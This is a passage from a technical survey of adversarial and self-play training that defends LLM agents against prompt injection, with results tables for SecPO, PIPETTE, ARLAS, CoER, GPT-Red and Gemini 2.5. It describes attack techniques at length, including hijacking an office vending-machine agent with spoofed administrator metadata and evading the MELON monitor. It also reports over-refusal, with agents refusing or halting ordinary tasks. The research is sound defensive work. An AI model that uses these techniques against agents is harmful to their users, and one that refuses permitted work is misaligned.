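| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 61.9% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 61.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 15.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 40.2% | 16.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 40.2% | 29.9% | 35.1% |

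Benign utility fell in every case, and it fell more with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed only 15 of the 97 tasks, down from 39. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the lower worst-case attack success rate in all six settings, but some of that robustness may come from agents failing before they get far enough into a task to do harm.

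This is probably because supervised fine-tuning shows the agent only correct runs. If the agent develops a habit of stopping work whenever an email contains an instruction, the training data has no example of how to recover and no penalty for the habit. Reinforcement learning does penalise it, because a run that ends without a summary gets no reward. But the reward covers the whole run, so it doesn't indicate that the agent was right to ignore the emailed instruction and wrong to stop reading.

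Meta-SecAlign's effect on benign utility depends on the model and the test. He and colleagues report that utility on AgentDojo fell from 40.2 to 29.9 per cent for the Llama version. Wang and colleagues report a smaller fall, from 27.8 to 23.7 per cent, with the same underlying model. For the larger Qwen version, Chen and colleagues report a fall from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent, and a rise on AgentDyn. They found almost no loss for either version on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so those tests would not have revealed the smaller agent's loss of utility.

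SecPO kept AgentDojo utility at 90.7 per cent, slightly above the undefended model. It also matched the undefended model's 71.7 per cent on AgentDyn, where the agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads. In one AgentDyn task, the user wants a different pair of running shoes if the pair bought that day has a rating below 4.0. The agent found that the rating was 3.2 and bought a better pair within the budget. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0 per cent of the AgentDyn tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals.

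### Mixing in clean tasks

A common precaution is to include tasks without attacks in the training data. He and colleagues add the same loss on clean runs in their supervised training, so the assistant also practises summarising an inbox that contains no injection. In reinforcement learning, they mix clean tasks with attacked ones and reward the agent for completing them. An agent that refuses or stops at anything suspicious then loses reward on the clean tasks as well.

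Their clean tasks suit this well because they come from AgentDyn, whose tasks include third-party instructions that the agent needs to follow. If they contained only plain facts, an agent could ignore every instruction in tool results and still earn full reward.

Wang and colleagues mix clean and attacked tool results within each run, so the agent cannot assume that every result is hostile. SecPO trains the model only on inputs that contain an injection, and uses clean inputs to obtain the preferred response and the reference probabilities.

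The agents in the table above all trained on some clean tasks, but this did not prevent the losses. We have no comparison with an otherwise identical agent trained without clean tasks, so it's unclear how much worse the losses would have been or what proportion of clean tasks would work best.

### Rewarding individual tokens

Reinforcement learning rewards a run as a whole, which gives the agent only vague feedback. PIPETTE's defender training tries to fix this by first teaching the agent to make two checks in its written reasoning before each action. The agent checks whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. It may take facts for the user's task from an email, such as a meeting time, but not a new goal. The undefended model writes the first demonstrations of this reasoning, and a judge model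 later rewards the agent for making both checks.

The next part takes advantage of the fact that the developer knows where the injection is. After the agent has acted on an attacked input, the system calculates how likely the same tokens would have been with each of two extra notes in the agent's prompt. The safe note quotes the injection and tells the agent to ignore it. The unsafe note quotes it in the same format and tells the agent to obey. If a token has probability $p_{\mathrm{safe}}$ with the safe note and $p_{\mathrm{unsafe}}$ with the unsafe one, its reward is

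$$\log p_{\mathrm{safe}}-\log p_{\mathrm{unsafe}}.$$

Suppose the assistant starts a call to forward an email, and the token naming that tool has a probability of 2 per cent with the safe note and 80 per cent with the unsafe one. That token's reward is about −3.7. Tokens that open the next email or write the summary tend to have positive rewards, because they are more likely when the assistant ignores the stranger. The system subtracts the average, limits extreme values and adds the result to the advantage for the whole run. Training can therefore still reinforce the good steps in a run that ends badly.

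Using two notes matters because any note changes how the model writes. With the safe note alone, a token could earn a reward just because the note had made the model end its reasoning sooner. Both notes should affect style in much the same way, so most of that effect cancels out in the ratio. The agent never sees either note when it chooses its actions, so it has to learn the behaviour without them.

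He and colleagues added these parts one at a time when training Qwen3-4B on PIPETTE's attacks. They tested each version on AgentDojo with ChatInject, a static attack not used in training.

| Training | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the whole run only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With reasoning checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
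| With reasoning checks and token rewards | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

The ordinary reward accounts for nearly all of the fall in attack success. Adding the checks mainly helps the agent finish the user's task while under attack, and adding the token rewards mainly helps it finish tasks when there is no attack (benign utility). However, the token rewards raised benign utility by only four tasks out of 97, with one training run per version. After the full training, Llama-8B's benign utility was 41.2 per cent, one task more than before training.

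The full method also worked on larger models. Training reduced the success rate of genetic search, with about 250 attempts on each of 40 cases, from 70 to 5 per cent against Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5 to 10 per cent against GPT-OSS-20B. The same attack succeeded in 30 per cent of cases against the version of Qwen3.6-27B that SecOPD's developers released. These figures can't be compared with SecPO's 8.8 per cent, because the attacker model here was much weaker and had fewer attempts. Training also lowered Qwen's utility under the genetic attack from 97.5 to 90 per cent.

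### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning, by Wang and colleagues, changes what the agent learns from each attack. It uses the recorded runs with template injections described earlier. For each step, the agent to be trained proposes three actions. An expert model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then receives the run so far, the exact injection, the correct action and the three proposals.

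The expert writes a short reflection in the form of private reasoning. It restates the user's goal, points out the injection and explains why the correct action is better than the agent's own mistakes, including what would have happened if the agent had acted on them. In the download example, it explains that creating the folder could let someone plant login keys. The agent trains on the reflection $C$ followed by the correct action $a$:

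$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(C\mid H')-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid H',C).$$

The method is still supervised fine-tuning, but the agent has to write its reasoning before it acts. The training data has 22,339 such steps, each with about 400 tokens of reasoning. After training, the agent has to write this reasoning without being told whether there is an injection.

Training with reflections cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard static attack from 7.6 to 1.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17.0 to 1.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Meta-SecAlign did slightly better on Llama, at 0.95 per cent. But the agent trained with reflections resisted attack better when Wang and colleagues trained a separate RL-Hammer attacker against each model and tested it on 100 InjecAgent cases. The final attack success rates were 98.5 per cent for undefended Llama, 69.5 per cent for Meta-SecAlign and 17.5 per cent for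 the agent trained with reflections.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on the same attacked runs with parts of the reflection missing. Without any reflection, which amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, RL-Hammer succeeded 60 per cent of the time, no better than the 59.5 per cent for the undefended model. With the first two parts but not the analysis of the agent's mistakes, the rate was 65 per cent, and with the full reflection it was 17 per cent. Recognising an injection was therefore not enough by itself, at least when all the training attacks came from templates.

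These results seem to conflict with PIPETTE's, where supervised fine-tuning without reflections left a worst-case attack success rate of only 2.5 per cent on Qwen3-4B. One likely reason is that PIPETTE's training attacks came from an attacker model rewarded for finding new strategies. PIPETTE's tests also did not include an attacker trained against the finished agent. Nobody has yet tried adding reflections to training data built from attacks found by a search.

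The trained agent also depends on its reasoning at run time. Switching reasoning off raised the success rate of static attacks on the trained Qwen3-8B from 1.1 to 14.3 per cent. The Qwen agents' system prompt includes an extra instruction to reason in the three steps, but this instruction lowered an untrained model's rate only from 17.0 to 14.8 per cent. The trained agent wrote about 14 per cent fewer tokens than the original, so the extra reasoning did not slow it down.

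Benign utility rose from 27.8 to 37.1 per cent on Llama but fell from 60.8 to 51.6 per cent on Qwen3-8B and from 57.7 to 50.5 per cent on Qwen3-4B. The recorded runs also demonstrate good tool use, which may have helped the weaker Llama agent more than it helped the Qwen agents. Training Llama on the same runs without injections or reflections would show how much of its gain came from the demonstrations alone.

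## Training attacker and defender against each other

Attacks collected against one version of an agent exploit that version's weaknesses. After training on them, the agent resists many of them, and its remaining weaknesses are mostly ones the collection missed. To find those, the developer has to retrain the attacker model against the updated agent. The agent then trains on the new attacks, and the cycle repeats. In self-play, the two models train against each other at the same time.

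### Why one round goes stale

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called ARLAS and uses it to measure how attackers go out of date. The agent works on text versions of web pages and holds made-up private details such as passwords. At every step, the attacker model adds an injection string to the page. An attack succeeds if the agent puts any private detail into a tool call.

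Both models first imitated successful runs by larger models, then trained against each other for 15 rounds of reinforcement learning. The researchers saved copies of both models during training, then tested the saved attackers against the saved agents on new tasks. The table gives attack success rates for Gemma 3 12B. An attempt is one run of the task.

| Attacker | Untrained agent | Agent after round 5 | Agent after round 10 | Agent after round 15 |
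|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 16% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| After round 5 | 29% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| After round 10 | 44% | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| After round 15 | 55% | 45% | 42% | 37% |

A developer who kept testing with the round 5 attacker would see its success rate fall from 24 to 19 per cent between rounds 5 and 15, while the success rate of the newest attacker at each point rose from 24 to 37 per cent. The agent did improve, since it resisted every saved attacker better than the untrained agent did, but the attacker improved faster.

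### What each player maximises

As before, $u$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and $v$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's goal. The two players' objectives are then

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}[v]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}[u(1-v)],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the attacker's weights and $\theta$ for the defender's. Both averages depend on both sets of weights, so each update to one model changes the problem the other has to solve.

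The attacker and defender can both fail, so this is not a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the email assistant stops working when it sees the stranger's email, the attacker gets no bank statement and the user gets no summary. Wang and colleagues call ARLAS a zero-sum game, but their reward rules give both models −1 in that case.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a method for agents that use many kinds of tools, explicitly drops the zero-sum assumption. Its defender earns 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it without obeying the attacker, and −1 for obeying. These rewards affect how readily the defender gives up. Suppose that if it carries on, it obeys the attacker with probability $p$ and otherwise finishes safely. Its expected reward is then $1-2p$, which is higher than the −0.2 for giving up whenever $p$ is below 60 per cent.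 Under ARLAS's rewards, which penalise giving up as much as leaking a password, carrying on is always at least as good as giving up.

### How training can go in circles

Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to resist the attacker's current strategy but forget how to resist an earlier one. The made-up success rates below illustrate this. The attacker can claim that the email summary is finished or present the theft as an item on the user's to-do list. The agent can specialise in resisting one strategy or resist both slightly less well.

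| Attacker's strategy | Agent resists the false claim | Agent resists the to-do item | Agent resists both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| To-do item | 60% | 10% | 15% |

Suppose the attacker starts with the false claim. The agent does best by specialising, since the attack then succeeds 10 per cent of the time rather than 15. The attacker then switches to the to-do item and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The agent retrains on the new attack and forgets the old one, so the attacker goes back to the false claim. Both models keep learning, but after many rounds the agent is no more robust than it was at the start.

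Training the agent against stored older attackers as well as the current one breaks the cycle. If half of the training attacks come from an older attacker that still uses the other strategy, an agent that resists only one strategy fails 35 per cent of the time on average, while an agent that resists both fails 15 per cent of the time. Resisting both remains the best choice as long as each strategy makes up more than a tenth of the training attacks.

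ARLAS trains the agent against attackers drawn at random from all those saved so far, while the attacker trains only against the latest agent. The final ARLAS attacker broke the agent trained this way 34 per cent of the time, and an agent trained without saved attackers 41 per cent of the time. The effect on the attackers was much larger, as the standard run's attacker broke the untrained agent 55 per cent of the time and the attacker from the run without saved attackers only 11 per cent. Perhaps an agent that keeps its old defences forces the attacker to find better attacks.

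With a uniform draw, however, the newest attacker plays in only about one episode in 15 by round 15. In the example above, that would be too few for the agent to learn a defence against a strategy that only the newest attacker uses. CoER avoids this by mixing the latest opponent with stored ones, and it stores old defenders for the attacker as well. Zhang and colleagues found that stored opponents helped the agent only slightly. It completed 54.1 per cent of attacked tasks safely with them and 51.7 per cent without. They ran that comparison once, so the gap may be partly chance.

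### GPT-Red's self-play loop

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example of this kind of training. Wallace and colleagues start with an attacker and defenders that already reason well, then repeat seven steps. The first six, described earlier, turn an ordinary task into a graded attack, from choosing the task and defender to scoring the finished run, and a developer could also run them against a frozen agent. In the seventh, reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender. This makes the training self-play, because the next attack meets a defender that has just learned from the last one. As in CoER, the attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites.

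### Rises, dips and the checkpoint grid

Wallace and colleagues studied the dynamics in smaller runs on direct injection. The attacker was an internal model trained to help without refusing, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models.

The attacker's success rate rose whenever the attacker found a strategy that worked, then fell as the defender learned to resist it and the attacker moved on to something else. The attacker made simple attempts to override the system message early in training, and only later produced text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, as in the Apple example.

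Such a curve doesn't show whether both models are improving or the attacker is alternating between two old strategies, because the success rate could keep returning to 30 per cent in either case. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested attackers from different points in training on earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version, and the earliest did poorly against all of them. If the models had been cycling, some early attackers should have done well against late defenders that had lost the ability to resist them.

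They also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

- a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt
- a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender
- an attacker trained by self-play.

On held-out direct injections, the third defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust. But training the attacker takes extra compute, and a frozen attacker given the same total compute might have done as well. Also, the test covers rule-breaking in conversations, which is simpler than hijacking an agent partway through a long task.

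Training only the attacker was a poor substitute for training both. The resulting attackers did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on a few strategies. The full run also used many different defenders to discourage this.

### The full training run

For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of OpenAI's past models up to and including GPT-5.5. The training covered all the environments for direct injection, indirect injection and harmful requests. It also included some ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay honest and good at following instructions. The run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

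GPT-Red then supplied attacks to help train GPT-5.6, which OpenAI calls its most robust model to prompt injection so far. Earlier versions of the attacker had helped train every production model since GPT-5.2 on a smaller scale, according to Wallace and colleagues. The production model therefore gets much of the benefit of self-play indirectly, through attacks that an attacker learned to write against other defenders.

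### GPT-Red as an attacker

Wallace and colleagues tested how well GPT-Red attacks systems it had not trained on. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own model.

One test used scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people wrote indirect injections for AI agents. The researchers removed the human attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human entrants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and clearly better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 or the human entrants. Because the competition had already fixed the scenarios and goals, the test compares only skill at writing an injection for a given place. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

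GPT-5.1 was also fairly easy to attack because its training had not included attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. When the researchers replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run on GPT versions that GPT-Red had not trained against, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

Another test involved a real business. Andon Labs had built an AI agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulation to practise on, and three objectives:

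- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest allowed
- order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50
- cancel another customer's order.

It achieved all three. The attack on the real machine included false metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system, but the evidence comes from a single system, and few outside attackers would have a simulation of their target.

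The last test used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker had to steal data in ten scenarios held out of training, which it could attempt in any order, using what it learned in one on the next. An untrained GPT-5.5 with the same tools did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Each attacker had three runs, so the difference is probably real, but ten data-theft scenarios are weak evidence about attacks with other goals.

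### The Atlas loop

Before GPT-Red, OpenAI was already using a related loop to protect the agent in its web browser, Atlas. The company described it in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published on 22 December 2025. The agent reads pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, so an attack can reach anything the user has logged into.

OpenAI trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning to hijack the agent. While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which simulates the agent's response and returns its full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft several times before submitting it. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers with equally capable models because they never see the agent's full reasoning.

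In one attack it found, a malicious email sits in the user's inbox. The user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across the email while doing so and instead sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. One round of this training produced a new version of the agent, which OpenAI released to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the findings to make changes outside the model, such as improving monitoring and adding safety instructions to its prompt. It can also include attacks seen in the wild by having its attacker imitate them.

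The post shows that a company can run such a loop on a live product, but it gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer the product became. The two models seem to take turns, with the defender retrained in response to attacks already found, whereas GPT-Red's defenders learn during the same run as the attacker.

### Academic loops for agents with tools

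CoER offers the most detailed comparison of training methods for tool-using agents. Its attacker can place several injections during one task, revising each based on what the agent did after the previous one. The attacker sees the agent's messages and tool calls but not its private reasoning. Programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved its goal.

Training has three stages. The attacker first imitates successful attacks written by larger models, because it would otherwise succeed too rarely to learn. The attacker and agent then train against each other. Finally, the saved attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the agent learns to copy the runs in which these models finished the user's task safely. This last stage uses 5,760 demonstrations, including some in which the agent never reached the attacker's text.

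The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on 1,187 attacked cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, averaged over three runs of each case. Safe completion is the share of cases in which the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal.

| Training | Attack success rate | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Agent only, against fixed templates | 31.0% | 46.7% |
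| Both models, latest opponent only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Both models, with stored opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then teacher demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training the attacker and the agent against each other worked better than training the agent against templates, but one attack in four still succeeded. Training on the demonstrations then stopped nearly all of those, so much of CoER's robustness comes from copying how stronger models respond to attacks. The earlier stages supply the attackers and a better starting agent, both of which helped in comparisons with the same teachers and the same amount of data.

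The 0.2 per cent figure comes from testing all of the agents against a single attacker with fixed weights, so it does not measure what an attacker trained against the finished agent could do. In the ARLAS grid, ten more rounds of training raised the attacker's success rate against the final agent from 19 to 37 per cent.

AdvSim2Real, from Hashmi and colleagues, adds a third player that writes the tasks. If the agent solves a proposed task with probability $p$, the task writer's reward is

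$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

less a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest for tasks the agent solves half of the time and zero for tasks it always or never solves. This keeps the training tasks useful as the agent improves.

For the first three rounds, only the task writer and the agent train. For the next three, the task writer stays fixed while the attacker and the agent take turns training. The agent keeps training on earlier injections, but it makes a new attempt at each one, so the training signal reflects its current behaviour. Hashmi and colleagues then tested the 4-billion-parameter agent in the simulated web against the attackers saved after each attack round.

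| Agent | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| After three rounds without attacks | 79.3% | 54.3% |
| After one attack round | 77.3% | 53.7% |
| After three attack rounds | 81.3% | 57.5% |

Two thirds of the improvement under attack came in the first stage of training, before the agent had seen any injections, presumably because a more capable agent is harder to derail. But a version that skipped the first stage and went straight to the attack rounds did nearly as well under attack, reaching 57.0 per cent. The first stage made more difference to ordinary tasks, where the version without it ended 4.7 points lower.

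The attack rounds raised completion most against the first saved attacker, by 5.8 points, compared with 2.5 against the second and 1.1 against the third. Against Kimi-K3, a much larger model that took no part in training, completion rose from 23.0 to 30.7 per cent over the whole procedure. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the agent against Kimi-K3 between the two stages, so some of that gain may again come from the attack-free rounds.

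The game in *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers more types of attack. The attacker builds whole adversarial tasks for an agent that works with tools over many turns, and the agent learns to complete them safely. The paper reports better robustness with no loss of general ability.

### Loops for chat models

Several other loops train chat models without tools. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn. The attacker disguises harmful requests, and the evaluator classifies the defender's answers. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for safe, useful guidance, so it does better by offering safe help than by refusing everything.

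Over 16 rounds, the largest attacker's success rate against a fixed Qwen3-8B model rose from 21.8 to 67.8 per cent. JailbreakBench's attacks on the largest defender succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time before training and 4.6 per cent after 10 rounds. JailbreakBench is a fixed set of prompts, so the second result does not measure how well the defender resists the attacker it trained against.

The attacker and defender can both learn to exploit a fixed evaluator. This problem is worse in chat than in tool use, because a program can check whether an agent sent a bank statement, but whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement. TriPlay-RL addresses this by training the evaluator too, using labels chosen by majority vote among several expert models. Another approach has the evaluator compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately, which may be harder to exploit.

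*MAGIC* also belongs to this group. Its attacker rewrites harmful queries into deceptive prompts, and its defender learns to recognise and refuse them. Hashmi and colleagues describe Self-RedTeam, another self-play method, as chat safety training too. The table shows which loops involve tools.

| Loop | Defender | What the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Agents with tools, and chat models | Injections of both kinds, and harmful requests |
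| ARLAS | Web agent | An injection at every step |
| CoER | Agent with tools in seven domains | Up to several injections per task |
| AdvSim2Real | Web agent in a simulated web | One injection per run |
| AgentSafeEvo | Agent with tools | Adversarial tasks of several types |
| TriPlay-RL, MAGIC, Self-RedTeam | Chat model | Prompts meant to draw out harmful answers |

Success in the last row is weak evidence about agents under indirect injection, where refusing is not enough.

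### Was SecPO the first success?

*SecPO* (Chen et al., October 2026) says that no published work had reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection. It discusses possible exceptions, saying that ARLAS gained only about 1 per cent on AgentDojo, even against weak static attacks, that CoER is concurrent work, and that companies keep their recipes private.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. ARLAS appeared a year earlier and reported lower attack success rates on both AgentDojo and new web tasks. On the web tasks, its strongest attacker broke the untrained agent 55 per cent of the time and the trained one 37 per cent, so the training had modest success. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had shipped an adversarially trained agent but published no figures. CoER came out about a month before SecPO.

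SecPO makes a narrower claim with stronger evidence. Its agent faced up to 800 attempts per task from a search method not used in its training, whereas the main results for ARLAS and CoER are average success rates for single runs. SecPO's code, data and model are also available, so other researchers can check the result. Its training differs from the other loops because the attacker model's weights never change. Instead, a search attacks each new version of the defender, which keeps the attacks up to date without training two models.

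### Who can afford it

Small runs that train both models with reinforcement learning are more feasible outside the leading companies than Chen and colleagues suggest. They consider such training almost infeasible there, which is true of runs on GPT-Red's scale. But university researchers trained CoER's 9-billion-parameter agent, and one attack-free round of AdvSim2Real needed only two GPUs.

Small teams cannot easily obtain a strong attacker. If an attacker tests 20 drafts before it submits one, each scored attack takes 21 runs of the defender. A group of eight attacks on the same task takes 168 runs, each of which may involve dozens of tool calls. The developer must repeat this process every round because the defender has changed. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not be able to train the weights and must then rely on the provider's adversarial training.

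Chen and colleagues reduced the cost of testing for others by publishing the injections from their training run and an attack pipeline that uses cheaper models than their original test. Attacking all 80 of their AgentDojo cases, with 800 attempts each, costs less than $200, so a university group can afford serious testing.

### Keeping or releasing a strong attacker

Successful training of this kind produces a capable attacker as well as a more robust agent. GPT-Red finds working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues report that it is easy to steer with examples or general advice. A thief could use it to attack any product that still runs on an older model. Keeping it private limits this risk but also prevents outside researchers from testing other agents against it or repeating OpenAI's measurements.

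Hashmi and colleagues released their attackers, arguing that developers should test a defence against an attacker that adapts to it. The attackers are small additions to a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained them only on synthetic pages and never tried them on real websites. Releasing them probably carries little risk, but they are probably also of little use for testing the strongest agents, and an attacker strong enough to test those agents would be dangerous to release.

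Most automated attacks rely on a language model to write them, so Chen and colleagues propose a different way to give defenders an advantage. The makers of the best models would have them refuse to write attacks, while developers of defences would keep authorised access. In the researchers' experience, recent Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mercury models already refused such requests, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not.

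Those exceptions are a serious problem for the proposal, because an attacker needs only one capable model that will help. The cheap pipeline that Chen and colleagues published, for example, uses MiniMax-M3.1-Flash to write the attacks. They hypothesize that training against a stronger, restricted attacker will protect agents from the weaker ones that everyone can use. This depends on the capability gap between the two kinds of model staying wide enough.

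## Robustness to attacks that were not in the training data

An agent that resists its training attacks may have learned to ignore injected instructions in general, or only to recognise those particular attacks. To find out which, the developer has to test the agent on attacks it has not seen. The table shows five ways a test can differ from the training data.

| What is new | Example for the email assistant |
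|---|---|
| Wording | The stranger makes a familiar false claim in different words |
| Strategy | Training attacks claimed the summary was finished, and the test attack presents the theft as an item on a to-do list |
| Attack method | A search wrote the training attacks, and a person writes the test attacks |
| Task domain | Every training attack was in an email, and the test attack is in a calendar entry |
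| Adaptation | The attacker queries the trained assistant and revises the email until it works |

Papers use "held-out" for any of the first four, so two held-out results may measure different things. Adaptation is usually the hardest test because the attacker can change everything else in the table while looking for attacks that the training did not cover.

### How a defender overfits to attack styles

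Training changes an agent only as much as needed to do well on the collected attacks. Suppose every injection used to train an email assistant starts with a notice in capital letters. The assistant can do well by distrusting such notices, without learning who is allowed to give it instructions. It will then pass tests with similar notices but fail when a stranger's injected instructions are polite and in lower case.

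If $A(x)$ is the probability that injection $x$ works and $D$ is the collection of test attacks, a static test estimates the first of these quantities, while an adaptive attacker tries to reach the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[A(x)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_x A(x).$$

Suppose the assistant always resists 98 of 100 strategies and always falls for the other two. On a test that uses each strategy equally often, the ASR is 2 per cent, but an attacker who can try all 100 strategies succeeds every time.

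Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that overfitting does more damage in security than in most other areas of machine learning. A translation program that handles only common sentences is still useful for those sentences, but an attacker has no reason to stick to the attacks a developer collected.

They compare the problem with earlier work on image classifiers, which small distortions can fool. Training on distortions computed in advance failed against attackers who adapted. Only optimising the distortions against the model during training gave meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of distortion used in that training. SecPO's search and GPT-Red's self-play also optimise attacks against the model during training. If the comparison holds, these methods protect mainly against the kinds of injection their attackers can produce.

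### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks came from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, genetic search and a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

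Three of the 12 defences rely on training against attacks. In every test case, attacks found by reinforcement learning broke Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and made StruQ models produce the attacker's chosen phrase. Genetic search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96 per cent of AgentDojo cases. Many of the successful reinforcement learning attacks imitated a system prompt.

Defences without adversarial training did little better. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four filters, but attacks got past it 71 per cent of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. Genetic search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about the second run. With information about how MELON works, it produced injections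 that told the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

These results show that successful attacks exist, but not how hard they are for an ordinary attacker to find. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and they let the search see the filters' confidence scores. They also attribute the failure of the trained defences to training on fixed or weak attacks. The results do not show how well an agent does after training against an attacker that keeps improving.

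On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. This shows that passing an automated test is weak evidence of safety against people. A typical person may not be better than the search, because the human result pools the successes of hundreds of people.

### Gemini 2.5 and the held-out calendar tool

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks and tested it with a tool that was not in that training. The team generated varied conversations containing made-up private data. They used TAP and two other search methods to write injections for these conversations, then used another method to expand the injections into many thousands of successful attacks.

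To get correct answers, they ran the model with a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted data. They kept only the responses that ignored the injection and carried out the user's request. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these responses with supervised fine-tuning, combined with reinforcement learning on attacks.

Each search looked for a single injection that would make the agent send out the user's passport number across many conversations. The table shows the share of held-out conversations in which the best injection worked. Against Gemini 2.5, one search never succeeded, and the others used between 1,560 and about 12,500 queries.

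| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but most of that drop came from beam search, which appends random-looking strings. The other two methods, actor-critic and TAP, write readable text. Some protection against actor-critic carried over to the calendar, but TAP succeeded there almost as often as before. All three methods also supplied training attacks, so the table doesn't measure robustness to a new attack method.

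The table does not isolate the effect of training either, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues think this probably made the readable attacks more effective. If so, training helped more than the table indicates.

They also ran a static test of 1,799 prompts, using five tools kept out of the adversarial training and injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The ASR fell from 92 per cent on Gemini 2.0 to 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. But TAP's new attacks on the calendar mostly succeeded, so the static test alone would have made the training seem more effective with new tools than it was.

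Adaptive attacks can also miss weaknesses. In earlier tests, Shi and colleagues added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and ran three kinds of attack against each. In 8 of the 24 combinations, injections designed for the undefended model worked better than those designed for the defended one. The researchers suspect that some defences made the attack search's progress harder to measure without making the model much safer. A developer should therefore replay old attacks as well as search for new ones.

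### What OpenAI held out from GPT-5.6

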